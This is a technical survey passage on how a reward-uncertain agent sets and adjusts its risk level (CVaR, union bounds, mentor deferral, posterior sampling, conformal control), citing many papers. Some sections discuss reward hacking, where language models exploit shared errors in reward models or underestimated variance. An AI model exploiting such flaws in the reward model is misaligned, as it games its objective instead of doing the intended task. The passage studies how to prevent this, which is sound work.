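If an agent makes 100 decisions with independent risks at q = 0.05, the probability of at least one failure can be as high as 99.4%. By the union bound, the probability of any failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so an overall limit of 5% allows each decision a q of 0.0005. With normal returns, this doubles the percentile margin from 1.64 to 3.29 standard deviations.

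Reward risk often needs less correction than this. If the agent faces the same doubt in all 100 decisions and makes the same choice each time, it is either right every time or wrong every time. The probability of any failure is then still 5%, but the total loss if the agent is wrong is 100 times as large. The agent needs the stricter level when its decisions depend on different doubts, as when each of 100 household tasks involves a different unfamiliar object.

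The correction also applies to an agent that keeps checking whether it has enough evidence to act. If the number of checks has no limit, the designer can set q at check n to 6δ/(π²n²), because these values add up to δ over infinitely many checks. In the earlier example of an action worth 0.5, where each judgment has an error with a standard deviation of 2, δ = 0.05 gives these percentile margins:

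| Judgments n | Margin with q fixed at 0.05 | q at check n | Margin at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.0003 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.000003 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00000003 | 0.34 |

The margin still shrinks as judgments accumulate, but much more slowly. If the average judgment is 0.5, the agent takes the action after about 415 judgments instead of 44. The union bound overstates the danger here, because each average is almost the same as the previous one. If the prior is also correct, the agent doesn't need the correction to control its error rate on average, because whenever it acts, the posterior probability that the action is worse than the safe option is at most q, however many times it has checked. The correction limits the errors from repeated checking whatever the true value is, which matters if the designer doesn't trust the prior.

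Two recent papers divide a failure probability in this way, although they do so for estimation errors, not for q itself. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) gives each of T rounds an equal share. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) makes each round's share inversely proportional to the square of the round number, so its method doesn't require knowing T.

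The same idea appears in reverse in Bayes-UCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier introduced in 2012 for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. It picks the option with the highest upper quantile, using a quantile level of roughly 1 − 1/t in round t. Uncertain options therefore look better over time until the algorithm tries them. To a pessimistic agent with a tightening level, by contrast, an untried option looks worse each round, so a stricter level can also stop the agent from collecting the evidence that would justify acting.

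### Levels that follow a schedule or a signal

Some methods let the level vary while the agent is in use. Wang and colleagues study a learner that receives a new risk level each round and has to keep its decisions close to the best ones for that level. They measure the total movement of the level as

V = |α₂ − α₁| + |α₃ − α₂| + … + |α_T − α_{T−1}|

where αₜ is the level in round t. If the cost function stays the same and the learner observes enough samples and their gradients, its total regret grows at most like T^(2/3)·V^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

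If the level only rises or only falls, V is at most 1 however long the learner runs, so average regret per round shrinks toward zero. But if the level keeps swinging by 0.1, V is proportional to T, and the bound on average regret does not shrink. This favors a few deliberate changes over constant adjustment. The bound also contains the factor 1/α², where α is the smallest level used, so changes raise it most for very cautious learners.

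Wang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated parking lot that sets prices to reach a target occupancy. In round 200 of 500, the target rose from 65% to 70% and the risk level changed from 0.5 to 0.8. The prices then moved to the new optimum. They describe 0.8 as the more conservative level, but in their CVaR formula a larger value is less conservative. The simulation shows that the learner can follow a change in the level, but it doesn't show whether the change was a good idea, because Wang and colleagues chose the levels as part of the set-up.

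Zeng and Dixit have a robot choose its own level. They trained policies for a four-legged robot at several values of q, along with a standard risk-neutral policy. On the real robot, a bandit algorithm repeatedly tried three of them. It favored the policy with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for having few trials. In separate tests, each policy made 15 runs on each terrain:

| Terrain | Policy | Success rate | Reward per second | Share of the bandit's choices after about 2 minutes |
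|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | q = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0% |
| | q = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0% |
| | Risk-neutral | 100% | 1.35 | 100% |
| Ramp | q = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0% |
| | q = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 100% |
| | Risk-neutral | 30% | 1.18 | 0% |
| Grass | q = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| | q = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
| | Risk-neutral | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

On flat ground and on the ramp, the bandit found the policy with the highest reward. On grass with soft cones hidden underneath, it ruled out the policy that stayed upright most often, because that policy moved slowly and earned less reward. With 15 runs per policy, the difference between staying upright 85% and 60% of the time could be due to chance, but the bandit would have made the same choice if the difference were real. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their method doesn't favor safer policies with low reward.

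The method also depends on the robot measuring its true reward after each run, which an agent that infers its reward from people can't do. If such an agent used its posterior mean reward instead, the bandit would tend to choose the least cautious policy, for the same reason that tuning λ on the posterior mean favors λ = 1.

Another signal is how familiar the situation is. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Eimer and colleagues, 2021), the agent chooses a new risk level at every step. It trains a neural network to predict the output of a fixed random network on the states it visits. A large prediction error suggests that a state is unfamiliar, so the agent becomes more cautious. The paper reports up to seven times fewer failures in simulated walking tasks than with other approaches to risk. The agents trained on a known reward function, so the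 risk in unfamiliar states was about outcomes, and the agent's estimated return distribution could miss it.

Reward uncertainty is different, because a good posterior is already more spread out in unfamiliar situations and the CVaR margin grows with the spread. Also lowering q in those situations counts the same uncertainty twice. A variance penalty makes the same adjustment implicitly. The extra caution makes sense if the designer thinks the posterior understates its uncertainty there, but then it would be better to correct the posterior.

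### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps the level fixed and varies how often the agent acts on its own. Its idealized agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a chosen β. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected return under any of these models. β corresponds to 1 − q, and the score is never higher than the matching percentile, because the percentile uses the most favorable set of models with that total probability.

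At each step, the agent hands the decision to a mentor (a person or a policy known to be safe) if a sampled estimate of what the mentor would achieve is better than the agent's own pessimistic score. Early on, many models are plausible, so the pessimistic score is low and the agent defers often. Watching the mentor gives it data about situations it would have avoided, so it keeps learning, unlike the cautious agent that never tries uncertain options.

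Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that, if the agent's class of models is suitable and β is high enough, the agent is unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. An operator therefore doesn't need to lower β to make the agent more independent.

The models predict rewards as well as observations, so the theory covers some uncertainty about reward. But the agent sees its actual reward at every step, unlike an agent that learns from comparisons. The results are theorems about an agent that would need far too much computation to run, so they support the design in principle but don't show how much a real agent would have to defer.

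### Schedules that only help training

An agent that trains only on its worst runs may never learn which behavior succeeds. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) therefore start with a loose risk level and gradually tighten it to the target. This schedule does not depend on what the agent knows about its reward, and it runs in the opposite direction from one that relaxes the level as feedback accumulates.

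Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapt this schedule to language models. In each update, the model completes a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model scores the results. Training then proceeds in three stages:

1. For the first updates, train on the whole batch.
2. Keep only the lowest-scoring part of each batch, and shrink that part at a constant rate.
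3. Once it reaches the target fraction q, hold it there until training ends.

Suppose training lasts 200 updates, and the fraction of the batch used for training shrinks from 1 to the target q = 0.4 between updates 30 and 190. Halfway through, at update 110, the model trains on the worst 70% of the batch. If the designer stopped training there, the model would have trained at a much looser level than the nominal 0.4.

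Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with prompts that began as negative movie reviews or toxic comments. The model had to continue them in a positive or harmless way. These are average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Risk-averse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
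| Toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation across the three training runs. The gain on movie reviews is less certain because the standard deviations there were 0.37 and 0.51. Risk-averse fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

The experiments give little evidence about the schedule itself. Starting to tighten at update 1 instead of update 30 raised the average score on movie reviews only from 1.57 to 1.62, and both versions tightened gradually. Lowering the target from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the score more, from 1.57 to 1.76. Each task's scores come from a single reward model, so the tail consists of difficult prompts and poor responses rather than reward hypotheses.

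A similar schedule might help with reward risk. PG-BROIL became unstable when λ was close to zero, so a designer could start training at λ = 1 and lower it gradually. Javed and colleagues trained a separate policy at each fixed λ, so their results don't show whether such a schedule would work.

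## When the posterior is thinly sampled or wrong

Setting q = 0.05 protects an agent against the worst 5% of reward hypotheses only if the agent has enough samples to represent that 5% and the posterior's probabilities are roughly right. If either condition fails, the agent can take much more risk than the setting is meant to allow.

### How small a tail the samples can show

With K equally likely samples, each has probability 1/K, so CVaR at any q up to 1/K is the lowest sampled return. A developer who computes CVaR at 5% over five reward models gets the lowest of the five returns, and would get the same number at 1% or 20%.

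As with the minimum rule for reward ensembles, this is a mild standard that gets stricter as the developer adds models, although q still reads 0.05. If the samples are independent draws from the posterior, a sixth draw has a one-in-six chance of being lower than the first five, because each of the six is equally likely to be the lowest. The lowest of K draws therefore sits, on average, at the 1/(K + 1) quantile:

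| Samples K | Average quantile of the lowest | Chance that no sample is in the worst 5% | Chance that no sample is in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the robot at the grey ground draws five samples, there is a 59% chance that neither harmful hypothesis is among them. The robot then crosses at every q, provided λ is above 0. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples, enough to put 20 in the 1% tail of their machine-replacement problem and 100 in the 5% tail of their grid world.

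Choosing the policy with the same samples weakens the protection, because the policy adapts to the sampled hypotheses and not to the others. The scenario approach, which optimizes over random samples of an uncertain quantity, bounds this effect. Suppose the agent maximizes its lowest return across the K samples, and the problem is convex with d free variables. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that a new hypothesis then gives a return below that minimum with probability at most d/(K + 1) on average. For a policy chosen in advance, the minimum is the only free variable, so d = 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, d is at most k + 1.

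With two features, as in Brown and colleagues' grid world, the limit is 0.15% for 2,000 samples and 50% for five samples. Keeping the probability below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 samples for a policy chosen in advance and 124 for one optimized over two features. Neural-network policies don't satisfy the convexity condition, so a designer who trains one should test it on newly drawn hypotheses.

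### The error in a CVaR estimate

For a policy chosen in advance, a standard inequality limits how far the sampled distribution of returns can be from the posterior's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative probabilities are too low by no more than

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2K))

In the worst case, the missing probability ε belongs at the lowest possible return, so the true CVaR is at most (range of possible returns) × ε/q below the estimate.

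With 2,000 samples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.027. The possible error is then 55% of the range at q = 0.05 and more than the whole range at q = 0.01, where the bound is useless. Sharper bounds exist. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) notes that for bounded variables the error can grow like 1/√q instead of 1/q as q shrinks, so it depends on qK, the number of samples in the tail. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, Thomas (2020) compares such an inequality with one he derived with Learned-Miller. The Thomas and Learned-Miller inequality scales with 1/q but needs a limit only on how bad the outcome can be, so neither is always better.

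These guarantees hold even for distributions with a tiny chance of an enormous loss, so typical errors are much smaller. If returns are normal, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean at q = 0.05 and 2.67 below it at q = 0.01. With 2,000 samples, the standard errors of these estimates are only about 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations. Brown and colleagues' sample is therefore ample for a well-behaved posterior, but it is less clearly enough for the heavy-tailed costs in their machine problem.

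The calculations also rely on independent draws from the exact posterior. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually produces a chain of samples in which each depends on the last, so 2,000 samples may be only as informative as far fewer independent ones. One reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper asked how errors in this approximate sampling affect the optimized policy. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows how to bound CVaR using samples from the wrong distribution, if the designer can put an upper limit on the gap between that distribution and the true one. In the simple bound above, the gap adds to ε, so at q = 0.05 a gap of 0.02 in the cumulative probabilities adds 40% of the range to the error bound.

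A variance penalty doesn't avoid the problem. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%, using the formula √(2/(K − 1)) for K normally distributed scores. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 models. The errors also don't cancel out in training. With five independent scores, the estimated variance is less than a quarter of the true variance for about 9% of responses, and a language model trained to maximize the penalized score will tend to produce those responses.

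### Models that share mistakes

Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reward model's error has a part common to all the models and a part of its own, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. Averaging K models then reduces the error variance only as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent models would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each with 100 human labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous votes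 matched the human majority 91% of the time.

Shared errors are worse for a cautious agent than this loss of information suggests, because the agent reads agreement as certainty. The following figures are for five models with normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1:

| Correlation ρ | Spread of the five scores | Typical error of their mean | Chance that all five scores are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
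| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 35% |

As the errors become more alike, the mean gets less reliable but the scores move closer together, so any margin computed from their spread shrinks. In the last row, the true value lies below even the "worst case" more than a third of the time.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that all the reward models share. Detecting it takes outside evidence about quality. If every response is worse than it seems by some amount h, which may differ between responses, and every model overrates it by the same h, the scores are the same as if the responses were as good as they seem and the models did not have this error. In the paper's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

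They also report that Eisenstein and colleagues, who warned about such shared mistakes, found in 2023 that reward models gave better protection when they differed before fine-tuning on human comparisons than when only their fine-tuning differed.

Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining scores from five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems, and each rule was used to pick the answer with the highest combined score. Using the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, while using the minimum or a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8%. These differences are well within the margin of error. There was no sign that a stricter rule makes up for errors the reward models share, but the test could easily have missed a modest benefit because only 3% of the generated answers were correct.

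### A posterior that settles on the wrong reward function

More feedback doesn't necessarily fix a wrong posterior. If no hypothesis accurately describes how people give feedback, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis that fits the feedback best. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes Bayesian agents with imperfect models of their environment. Its theory centers on the best-fitting model and includes an error term that more data doesn't remove.

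In the earlier example, an agent chooses between an uncertain action and a safe option worth 0, using judgments whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the action is worth −0.5, but people overrate it by 1 on average because they miss one of its side effects. The average judgment is then 0.5, and an agent that assumes the judgments are unbiased behaves as it did when the action was worth 0.5. It takes the harmful action after 69 judgments at q = 0.05 and after 114 at q = 0.01.

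The agent is safe while it has little feedback, but more feedback removes this protection. After 400 judgments, the posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The true value is 10 standard deviations below the mean, and q would have to be below one in a million to stop the agent.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies a similar problem with two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on the inputs where feedback is wrong, so feedback on any other input can't help the agent tell them apart. The difficulty depends on how common the bad inputs are, how biased the feedback on them is, and how much is at stake there.

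An overconfident agent may also stop looking for the evidence that would correct it. *Priors Matter* (2025) points out that agents which explore by sampling from their posterior explore too little if the posterior narrows too fast.

Two reviewers of Brown and colleagues' paper raised misspecification, and one called the handling of a misspecified prior the key issue. In the published version, Brown and colleagues refer readers who lack a good prior to Bayesian methods that reduce the harm from a bad one, and caution that BROIL "does not guarantee safety". They report no experiments with a deliberately wrong posterior.

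### Why a smaller tail fraction doesn't bring a hypothesis back

Lowering q in response to doubts about the posterior may have no effect. In Simeone's formula for CVaR, the worst-case reweighting can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most 1/q, so a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero for every q.

A very small probability is nearly as bad. If the true reward function has a posterior probability of one in a million, q = 0.05 can raise its weight to at most 1 in 50,000. A sample of 2,000 hypotheses will include it only about 0.2% of the time, and if it is absent, even the worst-case criterion cannot account for it. The KL adversary behind Hahami and colleagues' penalty has the same limitation, because it too only reweights existing hypotheses.

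Methods that move probability to new outcomes don't have this limitation. The distance that Ruan and colleagues use allows such moves, and so does a simpler one that Simeone describes, which limits the total probability an adversary may move. With S possible outcomes and n recorded cases, the true distribution lies within

√((S·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

of the observed frequencies with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the robot has records of 10,000 similar grey patches whose true values later became clear, and the frequencies match the five probabilities in the gamble. With δ = 0.05, the adversary may move 1.8% of the probability from the best outcome to the worst. This lowers the mean value of crossing from 5 to −4.9, so the robot goes round. It would need about 39,000 records before it crossed. The protection covers outcomes on the list that have never occurred, but not ones missing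 from the list, and it depends on learning the true value of past cases.

### Checking the posterior against people's judgments

A designer can at least test whether the posterior predicts new human judgments. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such a test for reward models that give each response a range of plausible scores:

1. For a held-out pair of responses, take the lowest plausible score of the first and the highest plausible score of the second. Convert the difference into a lower bound on the probability that people prefer the first.
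2. Group pairs with similar lower bounds.
3. In each group, check that people preferred the first response at least as often as the average lower bound.

The study applied the test to ensembles and Bayesian reward models built on language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The average violation of the bounds was below 0.01 for every method, while the error in the predicted probabilities was below 0.1. The smaller models tended to be slightly overconfident in their confident predictions.

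These results are encouraging, but very wide ranges would also pass the test. Simeone similarly notes that predictions that always give the overall average, whatever the case, can be perfectly calibrated and still not help in choosing an action. An average over many pairs is also weak evidence about a 1% tail.

Passing the test before training doesn't show that the bounds will hold afterwards. Optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the original data, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking as a consequence of this shift. *RewardUQ* used fixed benchmarks and trained no policies against its reward models. Designers therefore need to collect new judgments on the optimized policy's responses.

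Even then, the test can't detect a bias that all the judges share. In the example of the harmful action, new judgments would average 0.5, as the posterior predicts.

Checking a percentile of return directly is even harder because each task has only one true reward function, so the designer would need many comparable tasks with known rewards. If the true return stayed above the stated 5th percentile in each of 59 independently chosen tasks, the designer could be 95% confident that it falls below that percentile in less than 5% of such tasks.

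### Slowing the posterior down, or keeping a floor

A designer who suspects that the posterior narrows too fast can temper it by raising the likelihood of the data to a power below 1. With a power of 0.25, 100 judgments count as 25. The margin doubles, and the agent at q = 0.05 takes the harmful action after 273 judgments instead of 69. Kohli's result suggests how to choose the power when several judges rate each item. If nine judges count as 2.18, the power would be 2.18/9, or about 0.24. Tempering suits feedback that is less informative than the model assumes. If the feedback is biased, tempering only delays the mistake, because the posterior still settles on the same wrong value.

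Using several priors and acting on the most pessimistic result has a similar limit. The choice of prior matters a great deal when data are scarce, and it still matters later for features that the feedback gives no information about. For other features, the data eventually outweigh the differences between priors that allow the same hypotheses. No set of priors helps if all of them exclude the true reward function.

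The designer can set a lasting minimum level of caution by adding an unknown bias to the model of human judgment, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of, say, 0.5. The bias then acts like a feature that the feedback gives no information about. At q = 0.05 the margin stays above 1.03, and the agent never takes the harmful action.

The drawback is that the agent also never takes an action whose true value is 0.5, even when people judge it correctly. It misses any benefit below 1.03, however much feedback of this kind it collects. The size of the floor therefore matters a lot, and people's judgments can't determine it. The best guide would be past cases in which those judgments could later be compared with what happened.

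### Correcting the level from observed errors

Conformal methods use observed errors to correct an agent's stated uncertainty without assuming that its model is right. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the level after every case:

next q = q + g·(target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell below the stated percentile and 0 otherwise, and g is a small step size. With a target of 0.05 and g = 0.01, each miss lowers q by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so q is stable when one case in twenty is a miss. Starting from q = 0.05, the share of misses after T cases is within 96/T of the target. After 1,000 cases this allows a gap of up to 9.6 percentage points, which is larger than the target itself, but after 10,000 the gap is at most about one percentage point.

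The guarantee holds however the cases arise, even if they change over time. But it requires the stated bound to drop to minus infinity if q falls to zero. A bound from a sampled posterior can't go below the worst sampled return, so the agent would have to switch to an option known to be safe. The method also controls only how often misses occur and adjusts for them afterward, so it offers little protection if a single miss could be a disaster.

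Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, control CVaR itself. Their method starts with an imperfect model and a set of past cases with known outcomes:

1. List some candidate thresholds. For each one, use the model to choose actions that minimize the expected loss beyond the threshold.
2. Apply those actions to the past cases and compute the CVaR expression from the true losses.
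3. Add a safety margin for the limited number of cases and for having tried several thresholds.
4. Use the threshold with the lowest total, provided it is within the acceptable CVaR.

They tested this on aiming a radio signal at a user whose position was uncertain, with losses between 0 and 1. They used q = 0.2, a CVaR limit of 0.25, 12,000 past cases and a model with deliberately wrong parameters. The method met the limit in all 500 trials. A conformal method designed for percentiles exceeded the limit in 53.4% of trials, so controlling a percentile doesn't guarantee control of CVaR.

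The method assumes that past cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution as future ones, and that their losses have a known limit. It also needs many more cases when the tail is small. With 12,000 cases, 30 thresholds and 95% confidence, the safety margin is about 0.08 if the thresholds are not negative. Keeping that margin at q = 0.01 would take 400 times as many cases, or 4.8 million.

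The main limitation of both conformal methods is that they need true outcomes, which an agent that infers its reward from people lacks. Some tasks offer a substitute, such as math problems with answers that a program can check. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an ensemble's errors on such a task with 80 pairs of answers, but the safety margin was much larger than the estimate. They calculate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs. For open-ended prompts, they could compare the ensemble only with other learned judges. Rankings by two judges from different model families were weakly negatively correlated (−0.21), so at least one judge was a poor substitute for true outcomes.
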